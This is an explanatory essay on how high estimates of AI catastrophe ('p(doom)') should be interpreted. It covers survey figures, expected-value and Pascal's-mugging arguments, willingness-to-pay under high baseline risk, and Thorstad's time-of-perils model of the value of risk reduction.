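# How the case for action on AI changes when catastrophe estimates are high

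## What a high estimate of catastrophe is an estimate of

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence believe that it could end human civilisation. The most common worry is about superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. Its developers might fail to give it aims compatible with human survival and permanently lose control of it. Other worries involve people using AI to do something terrible, such as designing a new pathogen. Researchers and commentators often sum up these risks in a single number, half-jokingly called p(doom), which is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

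For years, the argument for taking AI catastrophe seriously was that even a one-in-a-thousand chance matters if the loss is big enough. Many estimates are now much higher, at 10%, 50% or in some cases above 90%, and someone who accepts one of these hardly needs that argument. They need to know what to do differently because the number is high. This includes whether to try harder or conclude that trying is pointless, whether the situation justifies gambles that would otherwise be too risky, and whether the world should stop building the technology or hurry to make it safe. The answers may also depend on whether the estimate is 10% or 90%.

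All of this depends on what the number is a number of, which is less clear than it looks.

### Outcomes and deadlines

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, publishes a ranking of estimates called *List of p(doom) values*. The group defines p(doom) as the probability of "very bad outcomes", such as extinction. The term usually means an AI takeover, but PauseAI also counts an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war caused by AI.

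Extinction, permanent disempowerment and mass death are very different disasters. Extinction leaves nobody alive. Permanent disempowerment could leave billions of people alive but never again able to decide anything important about their own future. Mass death could kill most of humanity, but it would not be permanent if the survivors rebuilt. Estimates vary a lot depending on which of these outcomes they cover. According to PauseAI, domain experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which measures how well people predict things, put the existential risk from AI at 3% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%. The study defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. Either figure could appear in a headline as the experts' p(doom).

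Some people specify which catastrophe they mean. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from Scripps News, quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describing it as "literally everyone on the planet dying", which he thinks is the most likely outcome. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, who spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Although the headline refers to extinction, Christiano's remark is about a permanent loss of control, which people might survive. The remark doesn't include a number.

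Reports of an estimate can also change its deadline. In the body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimates a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. This is a good estimate to work with because it specifies an outcome and a period. But the summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which cuts the time by more than half. The probability that something happens by a given date can't fall as the date moves later, so 10% by 2030 is a much more alarming claim than 10% by 2036, and both are more alarming than 10% at some point in the future.

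### Conditions

Estimates also differ in what they assume. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anybody will.

Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 90%, but sees only a one-in-three chance that anybody builds it this century. Her colleague is certain that somebody will build it this century, and thinks it would kill everyone with a probability of 30%. If they ignore other routes to disaster, both have a p(doom) of 30% by 2100. But she has good reason to work on preventing superintelligence from being built, while he thinks that is hopeless and would rather work on making it safe.

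The condition that matters most for action is what people do about the danger. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. This forecast assumes that governments and companies fail to act, and Williams could consistently hold a far lower figure for the world he actually expects. An all-things-considered estimate instead averages over everything that might happen, including attempts to prevent the catastrophe.

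A small calculation shows why one cannot stand in for the other. Imagine that someone sees a 75% chance of a serious effort to prevent catastrophe. She thinks the risk is 20% if that effort happens and 60% if it does not. Her all-things-considered figure is then

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 15% + 15% = 30%.

Now suppose that everyone hears "30%", decides that this is bearable, and stops trying. The risk is then 60%. Her 30% was never a forecast for a world without the effort, because the effort was part of how she got there. If instead somebody could guarantee the effort, the risk would fall to 20%. Another person might say 30% because he thinks the effort makes no difference at all, so that the risk is 30% with it and 30% without. The two agree on p(doom), and they disagree by 40 percentage points about what the effort can achieve. Anyone deciding what to do needs at least a pair of numbers,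 the risk if people take some action and the risk if they don't. (This is one attraction of Yudkowsky's proposal that people compare the policies they would accept instead of their probabilities.)

Real estimates have this structure, though it rarely shows. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, gives a p(doom) of 40%. According to PauseAI's note on his entry, the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Most of his hope rests on the pause he campaigns for, so quoting his 40% as reassurance about going ahead without one would misrepresent his view.

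Low estimates can mislead in the same way. A reader's comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, an article about how far the experts disagree, argues that some of the optimists presumably expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, it is a mistake to cite their low estimates as an argument against regulation, since expected regulation is part of why those estimates are low.

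An all-things-considered estimate of catastrophe seems to describe the situation of a single researcher or donor well enough. Hardly any individual can change the world's risk by more than a tiny amount, so the probability of catastrophe is almost the same with or without her work. This isn't true of a government or a large company. The estimate is also a poor basis for advice meant for everyone at once, because if everyone follows the advice, the efforts that the estimate assumes will change too.

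### The spread of estimates

Even with those cautions, estimates vary enormously. According to PauseAI, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that current AI systems run on, considers the catastrophe less likely than an asteroid strike. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it above 99%. PauseAI ranks both his estimate and Yudkowsky's above the risk of dying in ten rounds of Russian roulette, which is about 84% with a six-chamber revolver and a fresh spin each time.

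Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI (technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend), answered with a range of 10% to 90%. Although wide, that range rules out treating the danger as negligible or the outcome as settled. Geoffrey Hinton, another neural-network pioneer, earlier mentioned 10% and later said "Kinda 50-50", but PauseAI notes that the later remark was about good outcomes for humanity. It does not imply a 50% chance of extinction, because people survive in many of the possible bad outcomes.

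More estimates appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of human extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, though Klainerman notes that he gave no time horizon in that statement. Both spoke in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series in SMARTmania, relays Palisade's admission that the sample is skewed: it approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part,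 and safety teams are overrepresented. This makes the interviews poor evidence of how many insiders hold such views, though they are good evidence that some do.

A survey is better for that. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers on and off since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest round, and the fullest account of that round's risk figures is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. They answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026.

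AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The outcome therefore includes futures in which people survive. The general version of the question has no deadline and no condition, so the answers are all-things-considered estimates. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to the three variants of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The lower quartile was 1%, according to Hanania, so a sizeable group sees little danger.

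In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives strong evidence that the 2023 survey's result was not produced by worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This doesn't show that the respondents are good forecasters, and Grace herself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

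Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the general question and a variant with a limit of a hundred years both had a median of 5%, while a variant that covered only catastrophes from human inability to control AI had a median of 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be likelier than a broader one that contains it. Different people answered each variant, so chance may explain some of the gap, but naming a cause probably also made the disaster easier to picture. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that round, reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave an estimate of 10% or above, depending on the question. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the later survey, as Portfolio reports, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

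In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The article introduces this work in response to the question of whether AI will kill us all, and sums up current knowledge as "probably not", though with odds that remain worryingly high. But the institute's threshold is far below extinction, and its definition excludes a peaceful, permanent loss of human control. Its answers should therefore not be compared with those of AI Impacts as if they measured the same thing.

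Some critics, including Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, object that such claims are not falsifiable, which bears on whether policy should rest on them. Even people who accept the numbers disagree about what follows from them. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, according to Portfolio. Researchers were far less divided on AI safety research, with 72% in favour of more.

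### Percentage points, odds and log-odds

Comparing what an action achieves when the risk of catastrophe is 10% with what it achieves when the risk is 90% requires a unit for changes in risk. The simplest is the percentage point, which measures absolute change in probability. A fall from 50% to 49% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both one percentage point, although the first reduces the risk by a fiftieth and the second halves it.

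Odds express that kind of proportion. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, where "survival" means avoiding every outcome that counts as doom. If the chance of survival is 90%, the odds are 90/10, or 9 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds of survival.

| Chance of survival | p(doom) | Odds of survival | Log-odds (bits) |
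|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | +3.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 | +6.6 |

The log-odds scale is symmetrical around even odds, and it spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10% adds 9 percentage points, and raising it from 10% to 50% adds 40. In log-odds the two steps are nearly the same size, about 3.5 and 3.2 bits.

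One bit doubles the odds of survival, but how much that raises the probability depends on where it starts. A 1% chance of survival rises to about 2%, a 50% chance to about 67%, and a 99% chance to about 99.5%.

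## Why high estimates make expected-value arguments less necessary

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A well-known argument for working on AI risk uses expected value, and it can persuade even someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. It starts from the premise that the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today. If their lives count as much as ours, and extinction would prevent them all, then even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction has enormous expected value. On this view, a tiny chance of changing the far future outweighs the near-term effects of our actions (Kosonen 2023, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*).

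In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes an extreme expected-value argument, with septillions of future beings and a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping them. Multiplying 10^24 lives by a 10^−21 chance gives 1,000 lives, which few careers can match. Brennan thinks this is silly, partly because nobody can reason well about chances that small. Bizarre possibilities become relevant, including ones in which the same action does harm. *Exceeding Expectations*, a 2018 paper on alternatives to expected value, points out a related worry in decision theory, that maximizing expected value can require people to give up enormous benefits now for an astronomical payoff with a probability of around 10^−30.

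Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if they doubt he exists, because the reward would be infinite. Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is among the highest on record, objected to the comparison in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (2009), arguing that the wager fails because its probability is low and that high stakes alone don't make an argument Pascalian. He went further in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), saying he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He argued that people who plan their lives around one-in-10,000 chances of a huge payoff almost certainly get nothing, and that someone whose project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world should be able to find a better one.

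### Dangers of an ordinary size

The 2013 post is largely about a conversation between physicists before the Second World War. Leo Szilard had realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited about a 10% chance of dying from pneumonia. Yudkowsky thinks Fermi had no physical reason to go as low as 10%, so he doesn't treat the story as a success for multiplying small chances by large losses. Rabi's reply doesn't need that multiplication, though, because a 10% chance of death is already a serious danger.

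At high estimates, Rabi's argument, applied to everybody, replaces the expected-value argument. Its first premise is that the chance of catastrophe is large by the standards people apply to other dangers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) gives some of those standards. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The loss of the shuttle *Challenger* killed seven people. For a technology that might kill eight billion, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit.

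A 10% risk is a million times higher than the risk of a serious accident on a single flight, which is about 1 in 10 million. A flight takes hours, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a decade. But someone who took a flight every day for ten years would face about a 0.04% chance of a serious accident, so 10% is still more than 250 times as high. Even Brennan, who doesn't believe the 10% figure and would say perhaps 1% if forced to pick a number, thinks 1% is an ordinary probability that justifies strict regulation.

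The second premise is that the people at risk are alive now. Hubinger's estimate satisfies it, because the great majority of people alive today would otherwise still be alive in ten years. The 10% median in the AI Impacts survey doesn't clearly satisfy it, because that estimate has no deadline and the victims might not have been born yet.

A 10% estimate justifies action on AI under the ordinary principle that people should take reasonable steps against a serious danger to the living. This argument doesn't depend on future generations or astronomical numbers, so people who don't care about the distant future can accept it. It also doesn't require multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of deaths, which is controversial even when only living people are counted. In 2000, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argued that physicists should multiply their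 upper limit on the risk that a particle collider would destroy the world by the number of people who would die. The leader of the panel that had assessed the risk called this "absurd". When the estimate is 10%, people can decide that the danger is too high without settling that dispute.

A high estimate may weaken the older expected-value argument. A reader of Brennan's post objects that critics who mention Pascal's wager usually mean the small probability that septillions of people will ever exist, which is even smaller if extinction is likely soon. But a high risk of extinction soon reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe only if the danger would continue afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad's argument about long-run value centres on this possibility.

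### A high risk is not a large effect

There is a gap in the replacement argument. It says that people should take reasonable steps, which assumes that there are steps to take. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows why a high p(doom) doesn't supply them. (In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet in return for a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify paying.)

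Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is almost no chance that he can do it. He replies that this can't be a mugging, because the probability of hell is 50%. Obviously you should still keep the wallet, because your decision depends on the chance that paying him prevents hell, and you still think that chance is almost zero.

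The point is correct, and it applies to much of what people say about AI risk. "It can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the risk is 10%" is a bad argument for taking a job in AI safety, but a better one for government action. A commenter on Thornley's post says that people usually make the argument about what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepts that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated when the world or the US government is acting, but not when an individual is.

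He does think that an individual's chance is high enough, because his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through one time in 10,000, and at 1% each, one time in 100 million. Knowing that a chain exists helps very little in judging which of these figures is closer, or whether the person at the end could prevent a catastrophe.

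It is easier to start with a group. Suppose that 10,000 people work on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and that together they lower it by one percentage point. The average share of each is

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. That sounds negligible. But with eight billion people alive, each share is worth

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives.

A society facing a 10% risk doesn't need an expected-value argument to see that the risk is too high, but one person deciding whether to join the 10,000 does, because she will almost certainly make no difference. The argument for joining needs no premise about the far future, since all of the 8,000 lives belong to people who exist today.

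The figure is an average, and the next person to join may add more or less. She may also do harm, since people in AI safety disagree about which projects reduce the danger and which increase it. If her work has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, her expected contribution falls to 1,600 lives, and it would be zero if the two chances were equal.

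### Small shares of a joint effort

Some people would tell her to ignore a one-in-a-million chance. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day. Condorcet's threshold was lower, at one in 144,768, but her chance is below that too.

Gregory Lewis replies in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely act on chances this small and think it sensible. Pilots, for example, train for engine failures that most of them will never see. Voting is a closer comparison, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the decisive vote in an election with *n* voters is between 1/*n* and 10/*n*, which is below one in a million when there are more than 10 million voters. Anyone who dismisses such chances on principle has to say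 that voting for the public good is irrational in every large election. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, makes the same point about fastening seatbelts and building safer nuclear reactors.

The effect of a vote is easier to estimate than the effect of AI safety work, because election officials count the votes and political scientists have reasonable models of how often an election is close. Nobody has a comparable model of how 10,000 people affect the risk from AI, and the one percentage point in the example is made up. A commenter on Lewis's post suggests that a small probability is Pascalian when it has no solid evidence behind it and so could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis prefers to discount the estimate for its weak basis and then take the discounted figure at face value. That seems right, but the conclusion can depend on the size of the discount.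 Dividing the 8,000 lives by 100 leaves 80, while dividing them by 10,000 leaves less than one.

Another reply is that she should consider what the group can achieve, not only her own share. An Effective Altruism Forum *Summary* of Kosonen's paper gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth and many possible defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If there were 100,000 defences, each with a one-in-20,000 chance of working, someone who ignores chances below one in 10,000 would launch none, although launching them all would stop the asteroid more than 99% of the time. Kosonen concludes that people plausibly ought to consider whether the group has a real chance of making a difference.

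A commenter on the summary objects that an individual can choose only among her own options, not what the group does. This is a fair objection to the collective view, but it doesn't justify ignoring small chances. If she judges her options only by their own expected effects, joining is still worth 8,000 lives on the example's figures. She needs the collective view only if she has already rounded her own chance down to zero.

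Yudkowsky addressed this question in a clarification to his 2013 post. He wrote that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar has only a small chance of changing the outcome, and that this doesn't make the effort a Pascal's wager. It would be one only if all the routes to a good outcome together had a tiny chance of working. This lets him reject Pascalian reasoning about whole projects and still compare donations by their small effects. By the same test, the problem can return when p(doom) is extremely high. Someone who puts it at 99.9% thinks all the routes to survival together have a one in a thousand chance, compared with one in ten at 90%.

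Even if the numbers are right, she may feel that there is something wrong with choosing to fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this worry in *On expected utility, part 2*, using a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He defends the long shot in three ways:

- Suppose someone is indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a coin flip that saves twice as many or nobody. Seven such flips in a row turn one certain life into a chance of about 0.8% of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better on both counts.
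- Suppose the 1,000 people survive if someone draws ball number 1 from an urn of 100 balls. It makes no difference to any of them which ball saves them, so assign ten people to each ball instead. Now every draw saves ten people, which is plainly better than saving one.
- Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and the certain option saves one of them at random. That gives each person a 0.1% chance of living, and the long shot gives each person 1%. Everyone in the water would choose the long shot.

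The drowning case carries over most directly to AI. An average member of the 10,000 raises each living person's chance of survival by one in a million. If she instead saved one random person for certain, she would raise it by one in eight billion. Everyone should therefore prefer that she join the effort, even though she will probably achieve nothing. Carlsmith adds that choosing a long shot doesn't excuse anyone from trying to improve its odds, and that his cases are much tidier than real ones. As one reader says, in a real emergency it might be right to save the one person, because you could easily be wrong about the 1%.

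If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, his coin-flip argument also justifies giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of something better, which he calls a red flag. Counting only living people sets a limit. A one-in-eight-billion chance of preventing extinction is then worth one expected life, and a one-in-a-quadrillion chance is worth eight millionths of a life. An argument that leaves out the far future therefore can't justify pursuing a 10^−30 chance.

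AI safety still has to compete with other ways of saving people. In Kosonen's comparison, $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about 2.5 lives. She also estimates, conservatively, that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. This assumes that the risk is only 0.1% over the next hundred years and that the money removes a hundredth of it. At that rate, $10,000 saves 0.8 of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, so the malaria charity does more good unless future people count too. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, $10,000 saves 80 living people in expectation, far more than the malaria charity does. But if a danger that large is also harder to reduce, and $1 billion still cuts the risk by only one in 100,000, the figure stays at 0.8. A high p(doom) doesn't determine which case is closer to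 the truth, because that depends on tractability, meaning how far the probability of catastrophe falls for a given amount of added effort.

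## What one percentage point of risk reduction is worth at different starting risks

The value of reducing risk is separate from how tractable the reduction is, and it isn't obvious whether that value depends on the starting risk. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% removes a larger proportion of the danger than cutting it from 90% to 89%, but it raises the chance of survival by a smaller proportion.

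In the simplest case, a one-percentage-point reduction is worth the same at any starting risk. Suppose humanity faces a single danger, once. Let V be the value of surviving it, and count catastrophe as zero. If the risk is p, the expected value is (1 − p)V. Lowering the risk by d raises this to (1 − p + d)V, a gain of dV, which doesn't depend on p.

With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million expected lives, whatever the starting risk. If 100 worlds each faced a 90% risk, about ten would survive, and lowering the risk by one point would save one more. If each faced a 10% risk, about 90 would survive, and the same reduction would still save one more. Survival matters just as much to the people in that additional world however many other worlds survive.

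This calculation assumes that neither the value of survival nor the value of the resources people give up for the reduction depends on the starting risk. Economists who study risks to individual lives have found a reason to doubt the assumption about resources, and Thorstad's argument challenges the one about survival.

### The Russian roulette problem

Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but can first pay to have one bullet removed. Removing it lowers your chance of dying by about 17 percentage points, whether the gun holds one bullet or four. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) note in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* that people value going from one bullet to none more than going from four to three. This fits what psychologists call the certainty effect, in which a gain in probability seems more important if it makes something certain.

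Pratt and Zeckhauser think a rational person forced to play Russian roulette should pay more to remove a bullet when the gun holds more of them. If you pay to go from four bullets to three, you still have a one-half chance of dying, in which case the money would have been no use to you anyway. They call this the dead-anyway effect. It depends on money being worth less to you dead than alive, which is most plausible if you have no heirs.

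To see how large the effect is, let u(w) be the utility of living with wealth w, and give death a utility of zero. Let X be the most you would pay to remove a single bullet. Paying X makes you certain to live but poorer, and refusing gives you a five-sixths chance of living with all your money. At the highest price you would accept, these are equally good:

u(w − X) = 5/6 × u(w).

With four bullets, paying Y raises your chance of living from two-sixths to three-sixths:

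3/6 × u(w − Y) = 2/6 × u(w), so u(w − Y) = 2/3 × u(w).

You would give up a sixth of the utility of being alive to remove the only bullet, and a third of it to remove one of four. Y is therefore larger than X.

The same method works for any starting risk. If you pay m to lower a risk p by a small amount d, the highest acceptable price satisfies

(1 − p + d) × u(w − m) = (1 − p) × u(w).

Write u′(w) for the utility of one extra dollar if you live. When d and m are small, the benefit of paying is d × u(w), and the expected cost is (1 − p) × m × u′(w), because you only miss the money if you survive. Setting them equal gives

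m/d = u(w)/u′(w) × 1/(1 − p),

which matches the formula in Breyer and Felder (2005), *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*. Willingness to pay per unit of risk is proportional to 1/(1 − p). If we call it 1 when the risk is close to zero, it is about 1.1 at a risk of 10%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. The benefit of the reduction is the same throughout. What changes is the cost of paying for it, because at a 90% risk you have only a one-in-ten chance of ever missing the money.

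Large reductions are more complicated because someone who spends much of her wealth on safety becomes poorer, which makes each further dollar harder to give up. This "high-payment effect" can outweigh the dead-anyway effect. According to Pratt and Zeckhauser, the dead-anyway effect is relatively stronger when the reduction is small and the starting risk is high, as in a cut from 90% to 89%.

Evidence on whether people behave like this is mixed. Horowitz and Carson (1993), in *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life*, asked members of two parent-teacher associations to rank eight hazards, such as radon and car exhaust, by priority for government spending on risk reduction. Respondents tended to favour the hazards they considered deadlier, even after the researchers allowed for how many deaths respondents thought the government could prevent. But they were allocating public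 money, so the study doesn't test whether people spend their own money more freely when they expect to die. Breyer and Felder cite a survey in which people usually offered more money when the starting risk was smaller.

### Public money and shared risks

A patient with a 90% risk of death might pay nine times as much per percentage point of risk reduction as one with a 10% risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser say a health service should not therefore spend nine times as much on him. He spends freely because he is unlikely to live to use his money, but a health service spends taxpayers' money, which most of them would live to use.

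To find a better standard, Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before knowing their own wealth or health. If everyone were equally wealthy, they would want each dollar to go wherever it prevented the most deaths, whether the patients' starting risk was high or low. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore multiply each person's willingness to pay by the expected utility of a dollar to that person. In the simple case above, that expected utility is (1 − p) × u′(w), so multiplying by it cancels the 1/(1 − p) and leaves u(w). A percentage point of risk reduction then has the same value at every starting risk, as it did in the one-off case.

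The correction works because the people at high risk are a small part of the population. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's formula, the value of public money depends on the average risk across everyone. If there is a 90% chance that everyone will die, no taxpayers are safer than the rest, and the dead-anyway effect applies again, this time to society as a whole. Reducing the risk by one percentage point still saves 80 million lives in expectation, but a society facing a 90% risk would be right to give up about nine times as much for that reduction as a society facing a 10% risk.

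This applies only to things people would enjoy after the danger has passed. If the catastrophe is expected in ten years, money for hospitals this year is as valuable as ever, but money invested for pensions 30 years from now will very probably never be spent.

Insurance can remove the dead-anyway effect for individuals. Breyer and Felder consider a person without heirs who can exchange her savings for an annuity that pays out only if she survives. At a fair price, each dollar of savings pays a survivor $1.11 when the risk is 10% and $10 when it is 90%. She no longer leaves behind money she can't use, and the change in the annuity's price cancels the effect. She will still pay more for safety at a higher risk, but now because the larger payout makes her richer if she lives, so she values each dollar less.

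The result can reverse when a person has heirs. Someone who supports a family on her salary may value a dollar more if she dies than if she lives, because her family would lose her future earnings. A higher risk of death can then make her less willing to spend money to reduce that risk.

The assumption of no insurance and no heirs is fairly accurate for human extinction, though it looks artificial for a single patient. An annuity can pay survivors extra only because other members of the scheme have died, whereas extinction kills everyone together and leaves no heirs. The assumption is less accurate for a catastrophe that leaves people alive but permanently powerless, since they might still have some use for money.

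### When the danger returns

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges the view that reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, is astronomically valuable. People often cite high estimates of the risk in support of that view, but he argues that such estimates usually count against it. His argument supposes that the danger continues after this century, so rescuing humanity from a 90% risk may save it for only a century.

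His simplest model assumes that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Counting only the centuries it gets through, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose people can reduce the risk for this century only. If humanity survives the century, it gains the value of this century plus the expected value of the later ones, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. Lowering this century's risk by a fixed amount d raises the chance of survival by d, so it is worth dv/r. Lowering the risk by a fraction f reduces it by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = fv. These results are from the paper.

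| Risk per century | Value of the future | Cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99v | 0.1v | 1v |
| 20% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.05v |
| 90% | 0.11v | 0.1v | 0.011v |

Removing a tenth of the risk has the same value in every row, although that means a cut of nine percentage points at 90% and only a tenth of a point at 1%. A cut of one percentage point is worth 90 times as much when the starting risk is 1% as when it is 90%. It is worth nine times as much at 10% as at 90%, so the starting risk matters as much as it did for willingness to pay, but in the opposite direction.

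The model's gain, dv/r, still includes the one-off case. It is the sum of dv for this century and dv(1 − r)/r for all later ones. This century's gain is 0.01v per percentage point at every starting risk, and only the gain for later centuries shrinks as the starting risk rises, from 0.99v at 1% to about 0.001v at 90%. Accepting the whole model therefore hardly weakens the case for reducing AI risk for the sake of people alive now. Thorstad allows that some efforts may be cheap enough that their benefits to living people alone would justify them.

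High risk estimates reduce the value of risk reduction more for people who care mainly about the far future, and assuming that later centuries will be better doesn't necessarily change this. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. Thorstad writes in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about the paper, that under this assumption someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it. If every century has the same value instead, even permanently cutting the risk in every century by a tenth is worth only about 0.56v at a risk of 20%.

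### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to combine a high risk with an astronomically valuable future is the time of perils hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives the dangerous period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who suggested that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it.

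*High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and will probably live a long and happy life if she survives, so she should invest heavily in surviving. The other faces it for a year and has practically no chance of reaching the end, whatever he does about today's risk. He would do better to enjoy the time he has.

In the model, the dangerous period lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, and the future after it has a value of S. Lowering this century's risk by d is then worth

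(d/r) × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + d × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

If the danger lasts only one century, this reduces to d(v + S), which is the same as the one-off result and doesn't depend on the starting risk. If the danger lasts longer, the starting risk matters a great deal. The next table gives the value of one percentage point of risk reduction when the risk after the dangerous period is 0.1% per century, which makes S equal to 999v.

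| Length of the dangerous period | 10% risk per century | 20% risk per century | 90% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century | 10v | 10v | 10v |
| Two centuries | 9.0v | 8.0v | 1.0v |
| Three centuries | 8.1v | 6.4v | 0.11v |
| Forever | 0.1v | 0.05v | 0.011v |

At 10%, an extra century or two of danger makes little difference. At 90%, each extra century divides the value by about ten, because humanity would probably not survive it. (The paper itself works with a cut of one-tenth in a 20% risk. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, its text values that at 160 centuries of human life, but its formula and table give 16.)

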